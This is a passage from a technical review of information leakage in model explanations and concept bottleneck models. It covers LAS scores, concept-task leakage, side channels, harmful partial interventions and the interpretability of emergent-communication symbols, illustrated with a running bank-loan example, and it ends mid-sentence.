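A network that writes its explanation in free text can pass on the answer even more easily, by stating it. One common test of an explanation is *simulatability*, or how well it helps an observer predict the model's output. An explanation that restates the output passes this test perfectly. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that corrects for this.

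Their observer is a second language model, which they train to predict the first model's output. For each case, they record whether the observer is right when it gets the input and the explanation, the input alone, and the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, the explanation *leaks*. They then compute, separately for the leaking and the non-leaking cases,

LAS_k = (1/n_k) Σ (right with input and explanation − right with input alone),

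where each "right" is 1 or 0, n_k is the number of cases in the group, and k is 1 for leaking cases and 0 for the others. The final score gives both groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose the bank's network writes explanations for ten loan decisions, and eight of them leak.

| Explanations | Cases | Right with file and explanation | Right with file alone | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
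| Leaking | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Not leaking | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The observer gets eight decisions right with the explanations and seven without them, but the LAS is ½(0.25 − 0.5) = −0.125, or −12.5 percentage points, because the explanations that do not give away the answer mislead the observer.

Hase and colleagues tested four designs on multiple-choice questions about everyday life and on SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. The SNLI explanations come from a set of about 570,000 that Camburu collected from people and describes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

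| Source of explanations | Observer's accuracy, everyday questions | LAS, everyday questions | LAS, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| One model, explaining without its answer as input | 81.1% | −7.1 | −15.8 |
| One model, explaining its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| Two models, explanation first | 82.2% | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Two models, one explanation per possible answer | 88.5% | 10.3 | 6.7 |

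On the everyday questions, the model that explained its own answer gave the observer the highest accuracy, but its LAS was slightly below zero. Nearly all its apparent success came from leakage or from questions that were easy to predict anyway.

Leakage is not always a fault. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time on the everyday questions and 97 per cent on SNLI, because a good reason often points to one answer. But people seem to reward the leakage itself. When crowdworkers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, and the ratings did not correlate well with LAS.

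A good LAS also doesn't prove faithfulness, because it measures whether the text helps an observer, not whether the model used the text. In the two-model designs, the model that answers receives the question as well as the explanation, so it can answer without using the explanation. The best design generated a supporting explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

### Which remedies have held up

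Codes remain a practical problem. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its rationale network degenerated in most cases, typically by selecting the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other class. The researchers had to discard versions in which the two classes' rationales came from noticeably different positions. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that rationales also tend to be poor when the selector and predictor are pretrained language models.

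Penalties and opponent networks have reduced the problem but not solved it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor trained on a random tenth of each beer review. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training texts, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns. In joint training, even an accidental pattern can become a code, because the selector is rewarded for repeating whatever the predictor responds to.

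Liu and colleagues therefore added an attacker, which searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker finds full stops in negative reviews. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 answer on those words. On one beer dataset, this raised a combined score for overlap with human-marked rationales from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. It also raised the score of a strong earlier remedy, in which the selector and predictor share part of their network, from 50.8 to 57.7. But overlap with human choices measures plausibility, so the selector that passed on "disappointed" would also score well.

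Remedies that prevent the predictor from learning a code have worked better. REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains the predictor only on random selections, so the pattern of kept features is unrelated to the label and the predictor has no code to learn. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8 per cent accurate, and the separately trained network still identified 86.7 per cent from the pixels REAL-X selected. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) agree in *Hide&Seek* that REAL-X avoids leakage, but point out that its predictor must handle any subset of the features. A 145-word review has about 4 × 10^43 such subsets.

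Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but change what replaces the unselected features. In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If the selector replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day, 0 comes to mean "warm", and the explanation omits the one feature that mattered. Their method, Hide&Seek, fills in random values from the data, so the predictor can't easily recognise them as replacements. They found no leakage in their experiments, although their proof requires more realistic replacement values than they used. Hide&Seek also blends each feature with its replacement instead of keeping or dropping it, so it has no discrete bottleneck.

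Neither method rules out a selector that decides first and then picks words that look like its reasons. In a mixed review, a REAL-X selector could reach its decision from the whole text and keep only "nice", which its predictor would rightly treat as positive. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) prevents this by limiting what the selector can read. The selector chooses features in rounds, basing each choice only on the features already selected, and can't undo a choice. Such a selector provably can't encode the label or any unselected feature, because it never had access to them. The drawback is that it must make its first choice without seeing any of the input. That may be acceptable for a loan form, where income is always in the same box, but in a review the decisive word could be anywhere.

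## Can a symbol carry information that its name leaves out?

Suppose the bank's letter depends on both income and postcode. Of 1,000 loan files, 300 show a steady income, and the sender gives all of them an A. Of the other 700, it also gives an A to the 100 from one favoured postcode. The glosses are correct for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so someone checking a handful of files might well accept them. But 100 applicants get loans because of where they live, and the bank tells them that the network found a steady income.

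We can measure what the letter carries beyond its gloss by asking how uncertain it still is to someone who knows the applicant's income. If the income is steady, the letter is always A. If not, it is A in one case out of seven, which is an entropy of H(1/7) ≈ 0.59 bits, and the postcode removes all of that uncertainty. Seven-tenths of the files are of this kind, so

I(letter; postcode | income) = 0.7 × H(1/7) ≈ 0.41 bits.

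The letter's total entropy is 0.97 bits, since 40 per cent of files get an A. Only 0.56 bits of that are about income. Researchers call the remainder *leakage*: information that a symbol or score carries beyond what its gloss states. (Hase and colleagues used the same word for explanations that give away the answer.)

### Concept bottleneck models

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which compute their output from predictions of named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to predict its concept. The idea has since become popular. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

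Koh and colleagues tested it on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

Let x be the input, c the true concepts and y the true output. The sender g predicts the concepts from x, and the receiver f predicts y from the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them. In *independent* training, g learns to predict c, and f separately learns to predict y from the true concepts. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In *joint* training, both learn together by minimising

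task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · concept loss(g(x), c),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concepts did not worsen the model's performance on the x-rays, but they lowered its accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. They also let a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur correct the value and get a new grade. Entering the true values of two concepts cut the error on x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

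But in one joint model, which Koh and colleagues trained with λ at only 0.01, entering the true concepts made the grades slightly worse. This would be strange if the receiver were using the concepts as named.

### What a score adds to a yes or no

A standard concept bottleneck model passes continuous scores to its receiver, so its bottleneck is not discrete. Suppose the bank replaces its letter with the estimated probability that an applicant has a steady income, such as 0.83. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit, while a score with two decimals can take 101 values and carry up to 6.7 bits. A 32-bit number can carry up to 32 bits.

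The sender could use small differences in the score to encode where applicants live, giving steady earners 0.83 if they live in the favoured postcode and 0.81 if they live elsewhere. A loan officer would read both scores as "probably a steady income", but a receiver that treats scores above 0.82 differently can distinguish the two groups.

Joint training rewards such a code. For an applicant who has a steady income, the usual concept loss is −ln(score), so lowering the score from 0.83 to 0.81 raises the loss only from 0.19 to 0.21. If the postcode helps to predict the output, the task loss can fall by much more. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and tails. A sender can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

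In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for this by training models with only one concept each on the knee x-rays. They also predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. A model that used its concept as named should have done about as well as this second prediction.

| Model with a single concept | Error in knee grade, across the ten concepts |
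|---|---|
| True value of the concept | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 |

The jointly trained models predicted the grade far better than the true concept allowed, and almost as well as a joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. The single number meant to represent one feature of the knee carried most of the network's information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe method.

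### Leakage that nobody trained for

Sequential training looked fairly safe in that experiment, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it can still leak information. This can happen even though the sender finishes learning before the task is introduced, so its training doesn't reward encoding anything about the task.

In one experiment, a model learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from data with every 4 and 5 removed. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. The receiver, which predicts odd or even from the concepts, should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

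The receiver could do this because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look less like a 4 than others, so the scores rank the images by their general appearance. The ranking correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone correctly predicted whether a digit was odd or even 86 per cent of the time. Training did not reward the sender for conveying this information, but the receiver learned to use it.

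An accurate output is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts matter to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a predicted tremor score that is highly indicative of Parkinson's disease. That doesn't show that tremors themselves correlate with the disease in the data.

The problem grows when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independently generated numbers were positive. They gave the models only two concepts, the signs of the first two numbers. These signs determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third number, so predictions based on the two signs alone can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 per cent, provided λ was no higher than 0.1.

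Both scores carried information about the missing sign, each predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then added a third, unlabelled unit to the model, hoping it would take over the missing sign. It did not do so reliably, and the two named units still carried information about that sign.

### Leakage about the task and between concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how an incomplete list of concepts could cause problems in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. Training can make the score for tumour grade carry some information about spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade would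 then also erase that information, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

They distinguish two kinds of leakage. *Concepts-task leakage* is extra information about the output. If cᵢ is the true value of concept i and ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, then

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The subtraction is necessary because a relevant concept ought to carry some information about the output. Only the excess counts.

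*Interconcept leakage* is extra information about other concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Steady income and savings, for example, are related, so their scores should be too, but no more closely than the true values are.

Suppose the bank trained its network on the decisions of loan officers who had approved exactly the 400 applicants with an A. The letter then carries all 0.97 bits about the decision, while true income carries 0.56. The concepts-task leakage is 0.41/0.97, or about 0.43. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a slightly different measure, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information a score adds about the output once the true concept is known. In this example it is 0.41 bits, the same result as in the postcode calculation.

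Leakage can fail to show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data, with concept accuracies of 99.3 and 99.5 per cent and task accuracies of 99.0 and 99.1 per cent. When they entered the true concepts by hand, the first model did as well as a receiver trained on true concepts, but the second fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight versions of five datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with this shortfall at between 0.49 and 0.84. Raising λ reduced leakage, but never to zero.

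However, a leakage score near zero does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs. A standard concept bottleneck model had a concepts-task score of 0.052, and a design called ECBM had 0.002. ECBM's score was lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information about the label.

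### Rounding the scores

An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the receiver gets it. Scores of 0.83 and 0.81 then both become 1, so the difference that encoded the postcode disappears. Rounded concepts are called *hard* and unrounded ones *soft*.

Tests with meaningless concepts support this. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the labels. Models with soft concepts were still highly accurate, and rounding the concept values reduced their accuracy to about 50 per cent, as expected. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels of photographs. A hard model then performed at or near chance, while a model with continuous scores was almost as accurate as before.

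Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have no leakage by definition, but they use the term for models whose two halves were trained independently. Rounding alone is a weaker safeguard, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that hard concepts also leak, though less than soft ones. The bank's letter was already a hard symbol, and its mistakes still revealed the postcode.

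Hard concepts can also together carry information that their names leave out, even when every concept is correct. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through a set of digit images and used the side each image fell on as a yes-or-no "concept" that meant nothing to a person. They then trained networks to tell odd from even digits, either from the true yes-or-no values or from a sender's soft scores for them.

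| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Hard concepts carried less information than soft ones, but a hundred of them still raised accuracy from 50 to 78 per cent. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow more than a million combinations, enough to give each of the bank's 1,000 files its own pattern. Even if every answer were true, the receiver could still use the pattern to identify the file.

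The leakage scores can also miss a code spread over several symbols. Suppose the bank's sender transmits two yes-or-no symbols, "steady income" and "has savings". Some files lack the documents to settle either question, so the sender has to guess. It could make the two guesses agree for applicants from the favoured postcode and differ for everyone else. If half of these applicants come from that postcode, each symbol can be "yes" half the time whatever the postcode, and neither symbol predicts the other. Together they show exactly which applicants come from the favoured postcode. Parisini and colleagues' scores are computed for one concept or one pair at a time, so they would detect no leakage in these files. The researchers consider effects involving larger groups of concepts generally less important, but this code needs only two symbols and the output.

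### Hard concepts with a side channel

Hard models usually predict less accurately than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. The list of concepts may be incomplete, and the usual sender predicts each concept separately, so it can't account for the fact that an animal with fur won't have scales.

To fix the second problem, they had the sender predict the concepts one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. They tested this on the bird photographs, counting a photograph's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

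| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second row is a clear case of leakage. The model almost never got the whole list right, yet it identified the species as well as the others did. The sequential hard model came within a percentage point of the best soft one. Correcting its concepts by hand improved it further, but the same correction made most of the soft models worse.

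To handle incomplete lists of concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a *side channel* of unnamed yes-or-no symbols, using 100 for the birds and 20 for a second task of scoring how ill hospital patients were. They trained these symbols with REINFORCE. When they withheld some of the named concepts, the side channel brought the hard model's accuracy back up to that of a jointly trained soft model. They conclude that the side channel holds the same information that the soft model leaks.

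The advantage is that the unnamed information now has its own place. A user can switch the side channel off by averaging over its likely values, and can measure how complete the named concepts are with the ratio

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

In the loan example with the old decisions, income supplies 0.56 of the 0.97 bits that the whole file provides, so C is about 0.57.

Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel might also carry information about the named concepts, so that changing one concept would no longer have a clean effect. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked. On the hospital data, models trained with few named concepts responded to corrections exactly as well as one trained with all of them. But a side channel of 100 symbols can carry 100 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8, so the channel has room for the entire answer, as does the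 residual in Steerling-8B.

### Is some leakage necessary?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. Concept lists in practice are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. If the concepts leave out something relevant, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and people will not use it.

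Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let R be the unnamed part of the model's representation, and C̄ᵢ the part that changes when someone corrects concept i. The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Sufficiency requires the unnamed part to contain everything relevant that the concepts miss. Localisation requires the information about a concept to be stored where a correction will change it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong outputs when all the concepts have their true values.

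The main test used the bird data with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra unnamed units, trained with the penalty, identified 73.3 per cent of species, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without these units. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the first responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights in each receiver for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two independent models differing only in their random starting point. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

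These results show that corrections can still work despite leakage, but they are less convincing as evidence that the explanations are faithful. The unnamed units raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points, which means many of the outputs must depend on them. Finding five similar large weights does not rule this out, because 500 smaller weights can add up to more.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This is wrong for a strict discrete bottleneck. The concepts in such a model completely determine which species it names, even when it is mistaken, though they don't determine the bird's true species. The choice is between a full explanation of a less accurate model and a partial explanation of a more accurate one. Espinosa Zarlenga sees no good argument for the first. That seems reasonable for identifying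 birds but less so for loans, because whether leakage is "benign" depends on accuracy and corrections, not on what the leaked information is about. If the bank's network kept income in one unit and the postcode in an unnamed one, the postcode would still decide 100 loans, even though corrections to income would work as intended.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats leakage about the task as useful if designers control it well, but leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

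### Corrections that do harm

Four months after that defence, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined the two conditions in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They proved that correcting concepts can increase the loss by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

Correcting a wrong symbol can make the decision wrong. Suppose the right decision on each of 1,000 files depends only on income, and the sender's income symbol is wrong for one file in ten, whether or not the income is steady. An unnamed unit flags exactly those files, and the receiver reverses the symbol on every flagged file. All 1,000 decisions are right, and both conditions hold. If a clerk then corrects the 100 wrong symbols, the flags remain, so the receiver reverses the corrected symbols and gets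 all 100 decisions wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the conditions cannot guarantee that corrections are useful, since that also depends on how the receiver behaves. The newer concern is partial correction, because the training penalty covers only the case where every concept has its true value, while a person with hundreds of concepts to check will correct only a few.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on the birds with 80 different lists of 50 attributes, correcting the attributes in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 reduced the average loss, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the average loss rose above its starting value at some point along the way. They then added a second penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4 per cent and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while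 accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

The increases were small. Without either penalty, correcting all 50 attributes raised the loss by 0.0198, nearly four times as much as at the worst points with the first penalty. These figures are averages over many photographs, so they do not show how badly a correction could affect a single case. A person would not pick concepts at random, which could make the harm rarer or more common. Harm tended to increase with the amount of relevant information missing from the list, which is the situation that is supposed to make leakage necessary.

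### Wrong scores without leakage

Concept scores can also be wrong without leaking information. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied networks that are given concepts after training. A designer freezes a trained network, learns a projection from its activations to concept scores, and trains a new classifier on those scores. Although these models are called post-hoc, the scores are part of the computation, unlike a saliency map. Schmalwasser and colleagues call the scores "faithful" if they match the true concepts, so the term describes whether the scores fit their names, not what produced the output.

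High accuracy is little evidence that symbols carry only the information in their names. In one experiment on photographs with 100 classes, random projections replaced the concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of projections, and named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones. With enough projections, the classifier can reconstruct the network's original internal numbers without using the concepts' meaning.

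They then used 36 classes of artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures. For each set of concept scores, they compared a classifier trained on those scores with a fixed rule that uses the concepts as named.

| How the concept scores were learned | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From true labels on the same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
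| From true labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| From true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From labels by an automatic object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was perfect in every case, but in the last case anyone who took the scores literally would have done little better than the roughly 3 per cent expected from guessing. Random errors in the labels did little damage because they cancelled out during training. The detector's errors were systematic, so the projection learned them.

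Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that this failure and leakage can each occur without the other. An income symbol that is wrong for a random quarter of applicants is a poor guide to income, but it carries no information about their postcode. In the experiment with odd and even digits, a low score for "is a 4" was correct for every image, but the scores still leaked information.

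## Do the symbols mean what people take them to mean?

A symbol can have the wrong name even if it carries no extra information, as when the bank swaps its two printed glosses. How this happens depends on when the symbol gets its name. In research on emergent communication, networks usually develop their symbols during training, and people name them afterwards by looking at the inputs that produce each one. In *neuro-symbolic* networks, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, designers choose the names and rules first, and the network has to learn when each name applies.

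### Symbols for random noise

Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game left it unclear what the symbols stood for. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the game with a vocabulary of 100 symbols. In the first version, both networks saw the same two photographs, as in the original game. In the second, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the sender might have to signal "beaver" while seeing a different beaver from the one the receiver saw. This should have encouraged symbols for kinds of object, because the networks no longer had any photograph in common.

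Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained networks on vectors of random numbers instead of photographs. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Random noise contains no animals, so interpreting a symbol as "animal" cannot explain how the receiver found the target among noise images. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the symbols reflected low-level properties of the images.

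The networks' internal representations support this. In the first version, the similarities between images in the sender correlated almost perfectly with those in the receiver (0.98), but much less with those in the image classifier that supplied their inputs (0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the classifier and −0.27 in the sender. Images of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the classifier and 0.94 in the sender.

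The symbols may not have had fixed meanings. When the researchers switched the target to the other noise vector in a pair, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 per cent of the time. They suggest that a symbol expressed a comparison between the two inputs instead of a property of one. The switching rate is weak evidence for this, because a sender with a fixed code that assigned noise vectors evenly to 100 symbols would also change its symbol 99 per cent of the time.

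### What made symbols easier to interpret

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni got better results from a larger game in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021). Their sender had 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs. In some versions, they randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the training images so that the sender and receiver got different views of the target, which made exact pixel values an unreliable basis for a code.

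They also varied whether the sender and receiver shared the part of the network that processes images. Guessing would be right 0.8 per cent of the time.

| Training images | Image processing | New photographs | New kinds of object | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Unaltered | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
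| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Altering the images made the code easier to interpret but lowered accuracy on photographs, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing one with an opaque code.

It is less clear why different photographs were not enough in Bouchacourt and Baroni's second version. Their networks chose between only two images and used a pretrained classifier, whereas Dessì and colleagues' networks learned to process images from scratch. Choosing among more images is not sufficient by itself, since the networks trained on unaltered images also chose among 128.

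Even if networks fail to communicate about noise, their symbols may not have human meanings, so Dessì and colleagues compared the symbols with the images' category labels. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the best network scored 0.58, and a clustering method designed to group similar images scored 0.59. They also looked at random images for the nine most common symbols. One symbol seemed to mean "birds on branches" and another "dogs indoors", while others were harder to describe. Two overlapped, one covering mammals in the grass and the other living things in the grass.

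Dessì and colleagues call the code "partially interpretable" but did not test whether people could use it. Their examples do show that a symbol can have a sensible meaning without matching any single English word. Someone who tried to label the symbols using only the 1,000 category names would have missed "birds on branches".

### Codes that carry little more than the task needs

Training rewards a sender for helping the receiver succeed, not for describing the input fully. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* gives a lower limit on the message's entropy. If the sender and receiver are deterministic and the receiver succeeds,

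H(M) ≥ H(Y | R),

where Y is the correct output and R is whatever input the receiver has besides the message. Successful codes ended up close to this limit whenever the receiver needed the message: those that started with more entropy than necessary lost it during training, and those that started with too little gained it. Lower Gumbel-softmax temperatures, which make the training messages more discrete, brought the entropy closer to the limit.

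This helps explain the noise result. Choosing between two photographs takes 1 bit, and almost any measurable difference between them can supply it, so training does little to make the sender represent categories such as "beaver". An interpretation of a symbol is therefore more doubtful when it draws finer distinctions than the task requires.

The tendency to minimise entropy may be weaker in general. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) generated many codes by varying the training settings and found a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and task success. The paper does not regard this as strict minimisation and calls for more investigation.

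### Translating messages by the beliefs they cause

Looking at sample images is an informal way to put a symbol's meaning into words. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed a more precise way, in which a message and a phrase mean the same thing if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

Let x_a be what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes. A listener who knows how the speaker uses message z should believe

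β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b).

The same formula gives the beliefs that a human phrase z′ causes, using records of when people say it. The mismatch between the two is

q(z, z′) = E[ Σ β(z, x_b) log( β(z, x_b) / β(z′, x_b) ) ],

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible observations and the average over the contexts in which the messages occur. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

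In the leakage example, the sender gives the bank's letter A to all 300 applicants with a steady income and to 100 others from a favoured postcode. Suppose loan officers use the phrase "steady income" for all 300 steady earners and, by mistake, for 10 of those 100 and 60 of the remaining 600. Suppose they also use "steady income or a good address" for all 400 applicants with an A and for 60 of the other 600.

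| Message | Steady income | Only the favoured postcode | Neither | Mismatch with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0 bits |
| "Steady income" | 81% | 3% | 16% | 0.72 bits |
| "Steady income or a good address" | 65% | 22% | 13% | 0.20 bits |

The method would choose the longer phrase and so expose the role of the postcode. But it can choose only among phrases that people have used. If "steady income" were the only candidate, the method would select it as the best translation despite the large mismatch.

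Andreas and colleagues considered matching messages by the actions they cause instead. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. The hexagon is large. "Many" covers both the hexagon and a small shape, while "few" covers only a large shape. Matching by action translates "hexagon" as "few", which leads the listener to pull the right lever by giving them a false belief about the shape. Matching by belief gives "many", which is true but less useful for the game. The true translation is clearly better for an explanation.

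They also proved that matching beliefs limits how much performance can drop. If the mismatch is at most D, measured with natural logarithms, a listener who picks the best action given its beliefs loses at most √(2D) in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is loose. For the better phrase in the bank example, D is about 0.14, which allows a loss of up to 0.53.

In the experiments, the messages were continuous vectors, but the method also works for discrete symbols. In games about colours and birds, it beat both picking a phrase at random and picking the phrase people use most often in the same situations. The results were much weaker for a game in which two cars that could not see each other had to avoid a collision. A model of a human listener used translated messages to guess which of two situations the speaking network was in, and was right 57 per cent of the time, compared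 with 77 per cent for messages from people. The networks were right 85 per cent of the time with their own code.

### Glosses proposed by a language model

In 2025, Javar and Wakabayashi's *Concept Bottleneck Model with Emergent Communication Framework for Explainable AI* automated part of the work of assigning meanings to symbols. Their sender turned photographs of cats into yes-or-no symbols, and a linear receiver used these to predict which of four breeds each cat was. A language model proposed 26 descriptions, such as "slender body", and people marked which ones applied to each of 400 photographs.

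After each of five rounds of training, the researchers tested every pair of symbol and description for a statistical association. If the strongest association had a p-value below 0.1, they used that description as the symbol's gloss. From then on, the receiver got the human marks instead of that symbol. This makes the gloss true, but only because the value no longer comes from the sender.

The five matches had p-values between 0.0015 and 0.008, but chance could plausibly have produced matches this strong because so many pairs were tested. There were at least 24 symbols, so each round compared around 600 pairs. If the symbols were unrelated to the descriptions and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value in a round would typically be about 0.001. This comparison is rough because the tests were not really independent. One symbol matched "no visible whiskers", yet it tended to pick out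 a single breed, including cats whose whiskers were visible.

The final network classified all the test photographs correctly, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model with five randomly chosen descriptions averaged 71.5 per cent. The comparison favours the new method because its receiver also used at least 19 symbols without glosses. The test set had only about 40 photographs, and the result comes from a single run.

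Statistical tests can show that symbols are related to kinds of action without showing what the symbols mean, as Liu (2026) notes in *Probing the Latent World*. Liu attached a codebook of eight symbols to a frozen video network and found that the symbols' frequencies differed between kinds of action, with p-values below 0.0001. But the symbols carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the kind of action, out of the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry.

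### Correct answers from misread digits

Choosing the names and rules in advance seems to avoid this guesswork. In a common test of neuro-symbolic networks, a neural network identifies the digits in two handwritten images, and a fixed rule adds them. Training usually supplies only the correct sums, because labelling every concept is expensive. If the sums are always right, people may naturally assume that the digits are too.

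Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, explain why this doesn't follow. Suppose the training data contain only 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. Let a(0), a(1) and a(2) be the digits the network reads when it gets images of 0, 1 and 2. Perfect training accuracy requires only that

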